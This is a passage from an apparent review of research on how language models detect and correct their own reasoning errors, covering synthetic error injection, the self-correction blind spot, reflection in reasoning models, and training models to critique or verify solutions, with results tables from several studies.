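Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that a similar method helped much less. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving has no examples of how to return to its lane if it drifts, so engineers shift the camera's position in training and teach the car to steer back.

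The researchers fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one version on flawless solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors. In one multiplication, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered solution has 106,252 instead, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct addition. The model learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

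Training on the inserted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the models continue. The program that made the training data had inserted some of these errors. Others were natural errors made by the version of the same model trained on flawless solutions, and these closely approximate the tested model's own errors. On multiplication, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B flagged every inserted error and corrected 99%, but it flagged 78% of the natural errors and corrected only 40%. On Sudoku, it flagged 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones.

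Even when a model flagged its error, it often wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues write that this happened almost every time a model flagged an error without correcting it. That claim looks too strong for Qwen on multiplication, where exact repeats made up 25% of the uncorrected errors and can account for at most about 40% of the errors it flagged but did not correct. Sampling more randomly did not help much.

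Wu and colleagues considered whether multiplication was a poor test, since checking a product takes about as much work as computing it. They designed the Sudoku task because rule violations are easy to spot. Models still flagged almost no natural errors in Sudoku, which suggests that easy checking is not enough. But the task also counted a move as wrong if it broke no rule but filled a cell that still had several candidates, and these errors take more work to find.

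### How natural errors differ from inserted ones

The inserted errors in this study resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and drew 10,000 samples from their error program at each step where one occurred. The program reproduced 95% to 99% of the errors exactly. So the models had trained on much the same wrong numbers, yet still struggled when the errors were natural.

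Inserted errors tend to occur at different steps from the model's own errors. A program inserts them at random, so most fall on steps the model can do correctly. If a model gets 98% of additions right, it can usually compute the correct sum, notice that it differs from the one in the text, and write the correct one. The model's own errors all come from the other 2%, where it computes the wrong sum. Repeating the same computation to check or redo the step will tend to produce the same error.

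This would explain both the drop in flagging and the repeated mistakes. It is also consistent with the results of Ye and colleagues, whose probe was 99% accurate in general but detected only 60% of the model's own mistakes.

Ye's models may have avoided much of this difficulty because they only had to correct their choice of which quantity to compute. They retracted the choice before computing the quantity and chose a different one, and ruling out one bad option makes that second choice easier. A model correcting a multiplication error has to repeat the same calculation and get a different result.

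The two studies also used very different amounts of training. For the shorter problems, Ye and colleagues trained on about 51 million sequences of up to 768 tokens, while Wu and colleagues trained on 40,000 solutions. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues started from models that could already do some mathematics, but their result is compatible with the idea that models need a lot of practice to learn correction.

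Diffusion language models, which fill in or replace tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, show a milder version of the same gap. In principle they are suited to revision, but their usual training gives them no practice at judging tokens that are already visible. When three such models were given programs with a single wrong token, that token was the one they were least confident about in only 9% to 18% of cases. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, trained models to restore randomly replaced tokens. This made them better at finding and repairing errors than ordinary training did with the same data and compute. The advantage was smaller when the errors were the base model's own most plausible wrong predictions.

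### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also leave an error alone because it wrote the error itself, or appears to have done so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one, a user's message gives the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer stands in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

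1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

It is 0 if the position makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. Across 14 models without special training for long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. The table shows their accuracy, and its last column is for replies where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

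| Problems | Error in the model's reply | Same error in the user's message | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K with inserted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, errors from a language model | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The models could evidently solve many of the problems on which they left an error uncorrected. But the test scores only the final answer, and a model replying to a user can solve the problem again without looking for the error. The blind spot may therefore measure a tendency not to revisit a finished answer more than a failure to detect the error. The model also starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but not when it is in the model's own output. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of starting a new reply from the effect of who seems to have written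 the error.

There is some evidence that the difference lies in how the model represents the conversation. Tsui measured the average difference between a model's internal states in the two positions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to 31.4%. A random change of the same size raised accuracy only to 2.8%.

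Light fine-tuning worked well for Tsui, but not for Ye. Tsui used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. That fall accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot, but most of it came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors.

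The two LoRA results are compatible. Ye's models had never seen a correction before fine-tuning, but Llama's huge training set presumably contained many, so fine-tuning may only have made Llama use a skill it already had. Tsui also measured recovery from supplied errors, mostly on problems the model could solve, and Wu's models learned to handle that kind of error too.

The benefit of moving errors to the user's message almost disappeared when the errors were ones the models had made themselves. When Tsui showed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters their own uncorrected errors, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of the problems were of olympiad difficulty, but leaving out the hardest sources raised one set of results only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The blind spot is real, but this evidence suggests that removing it would fix only a small share of small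 models' mistakes.

### How far the synthetic results generalise

Ye and colleagues use iGSM to look for principles and do not expect developers to train commercial models on it. They recommend adding mistakes and corrections to pretraining data. iGSM is unusually well suited to this approach because it has one main kind of mistake, a program can insert that mistake perfectly, and the model can train on an unlimited supply of fresh problems. The gain on 23-operation problems was 16 points, compared with 4 points for SQL.

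Ordinary reasoning contains many other mistakes, such as misread questions and bad plans, which are harder to imitate. Wu's team tried prompting language models to insert realistic errors, but the errors were often implausible or explicitly labeled as mistakes.

Training on a model's real mistakes avoids the problem of imitation, but recent results are mixed. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to recover from their own errors. These models did better on difficult benchmarks than models trained to imitate correct answers, and they kept improving with more data after imitation stopped helping.

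*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found no reliable benefit in a small pilot. GPT-5.6 Sol marked errors in solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a teacher that had the correct solution wrote the repairs. After training, the models gave higher probability to the repairs for new problems but did not consistently recover from errors more often. As with RISE, a model can learn to predict good corrections without getting better at producing them. The pilot trained on at most 100 questions, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of the test questions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

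## How often reasoning models correct a wrong answer

Researchers in the experiments described above set out to teach correction, but in 2025 DeepSeek-AI reported that a model had begun to re-examine its work without being taught to. The company trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had only been pretrained. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote much longer solutions in which it checked steps and tried other approaches.

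Reasoning models make their corrections within a single chain of reasoning, without a message asking for a second attempt. They can re-examine a step without correcting it, so the relevant measure is how often they move from a wrong answer to a right one.

### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from partway through training, in which the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The printed excerpt doesn't show the model correcting an error, because the algebra before the interruption is right and the restart begins with the same squaring step.

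DeepSeek-AI also counted how often ten words that suggest reflection appeared, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. However, the developers doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200, and solutions became much longer. Longer solutions contain more of most words, so part of the increase may have little to do with reflection.

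### What base models already do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some of its solutions. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" partway through its solution and then gave a correct formula. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its correct solutions were also about eight times as long as the base model's.

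Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the length. DeepSeek's training method divides the learning signal for each response by its number of tokens. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages longer wrong answers whether or not the extra text helps.

They also sampled 100 R1-Zero solutions to each question that had prompted some reflection. For nearly half of these questions, the solutions with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

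Other studies found reflection in base models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models flawed reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could recover from it even during pretraining. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a small Qwen2.5 model reflected unprompted, though much less often than a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's solutions.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. It examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the trained model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One model with 32 billion parameters went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in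 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it.

In most cases, the word "wait" came from training data. OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after a further stage that included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning without producing visible reflection. Where reflection does become common, the model has usually learned it before reinforcement learning. A model may still check its work without using phrases that signal reflection.

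Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's existing tendency to react to errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors and after 19.9% of the error-free passages. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. However, models tend to catch inserted errors more easily than their own.

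### Counting changes of answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, or candidate. Human checkers accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 candidates. The researchers defined a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next, and classified it by whether the candidates before and after it were right.

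Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, many of which follow an answer that is already right, so it doesn't measure how often the models fix a wrong answer. Comparing the accuracy of their first and final answers gives a better idea. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, so reflection removed 3.5 of the 18.8 points of error, or about 19%. The table gives this share, called net repair here, for five of the models. Net repair subtracts any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones, so the true fix rate is at least as high.

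| Model | First answer | Final answer | Net repair, all five benchmarks | Net repair, AIME 2025 | Net repair, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 2% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 9% | 67% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 8% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 3% | 67% |

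The high correction rates on MATH may be inflated. Only 39 of Qwen3-8B's 500 first answers on MATH counted as wrong, and some of those may be extraction mistakes, since the checkers rejected about 6% of extracted candidates. If the program misreads a correct first answer, a correct final answer is wrongly counted as a correction. AIME answers are easier to extract because they are whole numbers.

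The overall gain from reflection was similar in a second test. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and by 3.0 on MATH, which is easier, so this test doesn't confirm that reflection helps most on easier problems.

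The models reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per solution on MATH and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. Much of this reflection came after the model had already reached the correct answer, which helps explain why so few reflections corrected a wrong one.

### What models learn from solutions with reflection

Kang and colleagues then asked what a model learns from solutions that contain reflection. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times, and made six versions of the training data by cutting the solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Qwen3-8B then finished each shortened solution. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the version with six candidate answers per solution covered 3,405 questions and the version with one covered 6,754.

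The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version. Training on six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, even though the models saw half as many questions. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points of that gain, and later correction contributed 0.3 points, or 7%. With solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was 3.8 points, of which first answers contributed 2.65 points and later correction contributed 1.15 points, or 30%.

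Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections improve first answers by showing the model several ways to solve a problem. But the experiment gave the models little chance to learn correction, because the first candidate answer in each training solution had to be correct. The added reflections must therefore mostly have confirmed answers that were already right.

Their next experiment addressed this by varying the share of corrective solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one solution in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and one in which every candidate answer was right. After a wrong candidate answer, Llama's next one was right 5.0% of the time when it was trained on no corrective solutions and 5.3% when it was trained on only corrective ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Accuracy showed no trend either.

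This is good evidence that imitating successful corrections doesn't teach a model to correct mistakes. It agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found before they developed SCoRe, although here the mistakes in the examples came from a different model.

Kang and colleagues found much the same result with reinforcement learning, even though it uses the model's own mistakes. They compared two models before and after this training on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, and the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

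### Errors caught before the first answer

These results cover only corrections made after a model has stated a complete answer. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 7,900 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,300 after it. If it corrected a mistake or abandoned a failing approach before that first answer, the method would not count it as a correction. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better correction before the answer is stated. Kang and colleagues' data cannot distinguish this from making fewer mistakes.

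Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, found that Qwen3-8B corrected errors much more readily during its first solution than during later ones. They inserted a message pointing out an error from early in the reasoning. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, while in 32.4% it only changed the wording and kept reasoning from the same mistake. During later solutions, it corrected only about 5% of such errors. Because the message told the model about the error, the experiment measures repair, not detection. Still, it suggests that counting corrections only in later reflections misses the part of the reasoning where correction works best.

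Jiang and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B went from a right solution to a wrong one more often than the reverse, whereas Kang's team measured a gain of 2.9 points for the same model. The results may differ partly because Jiang's team compared the first solution with later ones, while Kang's team compared the first answer with the final one. A model can write a wrong alternative solution and still return to its original answer.

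d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the reasoning, including before the first answer. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million solutions. About 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and these were usually less accurate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, 14.4% of solutions with a change were right, compared with 32.7% of those without one.

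This doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because models may change strategy more often on hard problems. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature reduced the gap from about 18 points to 8. The remaining gap could arise because models change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. The labels may also be unreliable. GPT-4o agreed well with human labels in this study, but Kou and colleagues found that labels from one of two language-model judges showed a fall in revisions during OLMo-3's training when human labels showed a rise.

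d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider each problem. Accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply a fix rate and a break rate of about 23% each, so the same prompt would stop helping once a model solved about half of the problems at the first attempt.

Evidence from larger models is more favourable to reflection. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from their internal states during reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in solutions where the probes also showed a large shift in the model's confidence, which suggests that these usually accompany real uncertainty. However, the evidence was inconsistent on whether the model's confidence shifted at the same moment, and a shift need not lead to a right answer.

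On the easier MMLU questions, the probes could often read the final answer from the model's internal states near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes' accuracy rose gradually as the model worked. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. A low rate of correction on easy questions may simply mean that the model had already settled on the right answer.

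Some corrections may never appear in the text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in hidden states instead of words. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three steps and then switched to another, and 52% of the switches ended on the right option. These models work differently from the ones Kang and colleagues tested, but they show how a count based on written answers can miss such switches.

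### Rewards for useful reflection

If ordinary training mostly improves first answers, developers can try rewarding reflection directly. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark passages where they refine their reasoning while still working on a solution. Each response earned a bonus of 1 if it was clearly better than the average of several responses written without refinement, and −1 if it was clearly worse. It earned −0.5 if there was little difference, which discouraged needless refinement.

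For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy across ten tasks rose by 8.2 points, and the model used 41.6% fewer tokens. But the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B make the cause less clear. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 73.6% on MATH and stayed at 88.8% on GSM8K. About four-fifths of its total gain came from two other tasks: MMLU, where accuracy rose from 46% to 75%, and a summarisation task. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so better formatting could explain much of a gain that large. The bonus also rewards any improvement in the response, so a model can earn it by reasoning better from the start.

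*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) proposes a reward based on whether reflections correct errors, but its measure of success counts a reflection as effective if the response containing it is correct. A model that solves every problem on the first try and then checks each answer ten times would get a perfect score without correcting anything.

Another approach targets the break rate. *Know When to Stop* (2026) penalises solutions that reach the right answer at some point but end with a wrong one. A program can identify these solutions from the reference answer alone.

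*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) reports the opposite pattern from Kang and colleagues. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about videos and then reflect, rewarding only the final answer, reflection went from harmful to helpful while first answers did not improve. They explain that being right the first time raises the probability of a right final answer from f, the fix rate, to 1 − b, where b is the break rate. A right first answer is therefore worth only

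1 − b − f

in expected reward. With a break rate of 5% and a fix rate of 20%, it is worth 0.75, and with a fix rate of 60%, only 0.35. The better a model becomes at correcting, the less this reward encourages it to be right the first time.

This may partly reconcile the two results. The mathematics models in the table repaired a modest share of their errors, so a right first answer probably kept most of its value in training. But the formula alone doesn't explain why the video model's first answers failed to improve, because the model still had some incentive to get them right. The researchers also found that updates that improve reflection can work against those that improve the first answer.

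### Newer models

Most of these measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models Kou and colleagues tested, solved 96.4% of 500 MATH problems and wrote "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.8 to 3.9 times for three older Qwen3 models. It may re-examine its work less often, or it may use other words when it does. The count doesn't show how often the model corrects an error, and MATH is now too easy to measure this well, because the model left only about 18 of the 500 problems unsolved.

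Evidence on the strongest closed models is harder to obtain because counting candidate answers requires the full reasoning text, which their developers generally do not release. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most accurate model in Kang and colleagues' study, gained only 1.5 points from reflection, but it had the fewest errors left to fix.

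## Training a model to judge solutions instead of writing them

Correcting a solution starts with judging it, and developers can train that skill by itself, by having the model assess solutions without writing any. If judging were easier to learn than solving, and also improved solving, developers could teach a model to reason by training it to judge. Two studies tested this by training the same models to judge solutions and, separately, to write them. One study used supervised fine-tuning, and the other used reinforcement learning.

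### Imitating critiques

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used WebInstruct, a collection of questions from educational and quiz websites, about 65% of them on mathematics. Earlier language models had extracted and polished the answers, but nobody had verified them. The researchers built four training sets of 50,000 examples each. The first kept the unverified answers, the second kept only answers that GPT-4o judged correct, the third used GPT-4o's own answers to the questions, and the fourth paired unverified answers with GPT-4o's critiques. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers in the fourth set correct.

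With the three sets of answers, the model learned to write the answer when given the question. With the critiques, it read a question x and an answer y and learned to write the critique c, by maximising

log P(c | x, y).

According to one of the unverified answers, mitosis, a form of cell division, helps to produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique marks the answer as wrong because a different process, meiosis, produces them. At test time, every model solved the problems without a critique step. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

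| Model | Before training | Unverified answers | Verified answers | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of answers by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so the model learns from more text. When Wang and colleagues selected critiques about as long as ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2%, so length explains at most about 2 of the 6.7 points.

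The imitation baselines were weak, however. Training Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-4o's answers lowered its GSM8K score from 85.4% to 77.4%. Critique training may therefore have done better partly because it does less damage to a model's existing problem-solving. But this can't fully explain the advantage, because critique training also beat the untrained models by 7 to 19 points.

The benefit was easy to undo. Further training on 50,000 good solutions from another dataset lowered the critique-trained model's average from 57.1% to 51.6%, not far above the 49.7% achieved by training on those solutions alone.

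### Better at solving, but not at checking itself

A model trained to critique solutions might also be good at critiquing its own. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of having it do this at test time. In the first, the model solved the problem, critiqued its solution and corrected it in a single response. In the second, it wrote the critique separately and, if it rejected the solution, tried again, up to eight times.

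Both methods lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.6 to 1.7 points compared with solving directly at the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, they usually lowered accuracy too, but raised it slightly at the highest temperature. Self-critique needed some randomness to avoid repeating the same solution, and the randomness itself reduced accuracy. The best self-critique result on MATH was 77.9%, while direct solving without randomness scored 80.2%.

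The model judged solutions inconsistently. In one problem, Chandra has four bowls and four glasses in matching colours, and the question is how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible. The model accepted a solution that gave 1 and rejected one that gave the right answer, 16. Rejecting a wrong solution often didn't help, because the next attempt could repeat the fault or add a new one. In the two-step method, the printed prompt for a new attempt contains only the question, so the critique could not guide the attempt it triggered.

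Critique training thus made models better at solving problems without producing useful self-correction. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions with reflection, most of the gain came from better first answers.

### How much comes from the teacher

GPT-4o wrote the critiques, so the student may have learned some of GPT-4o's mathematics instead of learning to judge solutions. The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers partly controls for this, since GPT-4o wrote both sets. But a critique can show both a mistake and the right reasoning, which may teach more than an answer does.

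When trained on critiques from a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0%. That was about 5 points less than with GPT-4o's critiques, but still slightly more than the 50.4% it reached with GPT-4o's answers. So the teacher's ability matters, but critiques seem to be better training data than answers. The critiques don't have to be flawless to help, since Wang and colleagues found inaccuracies in about 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques they inspected.

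Training on critiques has a much smaller advantage without a stronger teacher. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* had four reasoning models critique their own solutions, and kept the critiques that led to the reference answer. Training on these gave average scores 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than training on an equal number of the models' own correct solutions. The models were already strong, which may have left less to gain.

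The same researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the WebInstruct critiques, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the fall to the short reasoning in those critiques, which doesn't suit a model that normally reasons at length.

A model may also need very little new knowledge to benefit. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used only one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten models wrote 100 solutions to it, seven stronger models critiqued them, and the researchers kept 600 critiques. Training on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six benchmarks from 27.3% to 42.2%, whereas training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered it to 22.9%.

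One problem about wind pressure can't contain the mathematics needed for six benchmarks, so the critiques must mostly have helped the model use abilities it already had. The starting score was probably too low. Another team had measured 32.2% for the same model before training, which would reduce the gain to 10 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained only 4.2 points, and results were mixed for models already trained to reason well.

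The critiques may not even have to be right. In the example printed in the paper, the critique approves a solution that gives the wind speed as 12 miles per hour. It calculates (1/256)(4)(12³) as 32, the required pressure, but the product is 27. The researchers filtered out critiques they found to be wrong, so such errors may be rare. Still, the example makes it harder to credit the whole gain to careful practice at finding mistakes.

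### Rewarding only the verdict

Reinforcement learning can train a model to judge solutions without a teacher's critiques. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. One version was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for judging whether its own answers were right.

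At each training step, the judging version wrote eight answers to each of 128 questions. A program graded them against reference answers, dropped questions where all eight were wrong, and selected 128 answers, half of them right. The model then judged each selected answer eight times and earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the program's. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and eight responses to each.

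The table shows how well each version solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and how many tokens it used per solution.

| Model | Accuracy after practice at solving | Accuracy after practice at judging | Tokens after practice at solving | Tokens after practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
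| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training a model to judge solutions improved its problem solving about as much as training it to solve problems did, and the 7B model used only about a quarter as many tokens. This is one of the most direct comparisons of the two kinds of learning. The result is surprising because the model trained to judge was never rewarded for solving problems.

The 7B judging version scored higher on MATH (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). Longer reasoning may have been worth the extra computation on the harder competition problems.

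The main comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it is also unclear how much either kind of practice helped. Chen and colleagues report majority-vote results for the untrained 1.5B model on four of the benchmarks. Its average was about 23%, the same as after practice at solving, compared with about 25% after practice at judging. Voting can hide improvements in single attempts, but the model that practiced solving may have been a weak baseline.

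Compute was also unequal. The judging version had to write answers before it could judge them, so it produced about twice as many responses per step. The amount of extra compute depends on the length of those responses, which the number of steps doesn't reflect.

### What each kind of practice does for judging

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to judge solutions also makes it better at solving problems, but not the reverse. They tested this by asking the models to judge solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

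| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After practice at solving | After practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two smaller models fit the conclusion, but the 7B model doesn't. Training it to write solutions raised its score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge them. With only three models, it's hard to tell whether this is a trend with size or an exception.

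The answer may also depend on what the judge sees. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that models better at solving problems also tended to be better at judging solutions when they saw only the final answer (a correlation of 0.63), but tended to be worse when they saw the full reasoning (−0.53). A good solver can check a final answer by working out its own, but following someone else's argument and finding the faulty step may require a different skill.

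### Why judging might teach solving

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to judge learns to notice when its reasoning is going wrong, so it checks its work only when necessary. To test this, they took solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps with mistakes in them. The model trained to judge recovered from these openings much more often than the one trained to solve or the untrained model. But Wu and colleagues found that a model can correct inserted errors far more easily than its own.

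A simpler explanation is that judging includes a good deal of solving. In the paper's notation, the judge reads the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, so the natural way to judge is to solve the problem again and compare the answers.

Suppose a model judges an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the two answers. If the answer it is judging is right, its verdict is correct only when its own solution is also right, so the reward is exactly the same as when it trains to solve problems. If the answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for a correct solution, but also for any wrong solution that ends in a different answer. These cases teach the model less, mainly to avoid reaching the same wrong answer. Since half of the selected answers were right, about half of the training in judging could work as ordinary training in solving.

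This would also explain why rewarding the models only for judging solutions made them better at solving problems. It doesn't explain why their solutions were shorter, though these may be closer to what the models wrote before training, since the judging practice didn't reward longer solutions to the original problems.

The program needed the reference answer to mark each judgement, so the supervision was no weaker than in ordinary training. In principle, someone who can recognise a right answer but not find one could provide the same labels, but the experiment doesn't test whether those labels would be accurate enough.

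*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) comes closer to testing weaker supervision, because it used preferences instead of reference answers. It trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two responses, using about 40,000 pairs with known preferences. The model also became better at answering questions itself across a wide range of tasks, which is some evidence that a model can improve at solving without being told the right answers.

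### Too much practice at judging

Training only on judging worked less well for code. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on about 23,000 programming problems. In some of the examples, the model judged another model's program instead of writing its own, and earned a reward for the right verdict. A program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so some programs labeled correct had bugs.

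| Share of examples spent on judging | Average coding score | LiveCodeBench | Harder BigCodeBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8 | 54.2 | 20.9 |
| 0% | 45.7 | 56.6 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 56.0 | 22.3 |
| 100% | 44.5 | 56.6 | 17.6 |

The mixture with 20% judging did best, and practice at judging alone left the average score slightly below the untrained model's. Ruan and colleagues suspect that too much practice at judging biases a model towards assessing programs instead of writing complete ones. Most of the decline came from the harder BigCodeBench tasks. On LiveCodeBench, practice at judging alone did as well as practice at solving alone.

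Several differences could explain why training on judging alone worked for Chen's models but not here. A whole program gives the judge more to inspect than a final answer does, so the model may be able to reach a verdict without writing its own program, and would then get less practice at solving problems. The programs also came from another model, and Qwen3-4B had already had extensive training in reasoning.

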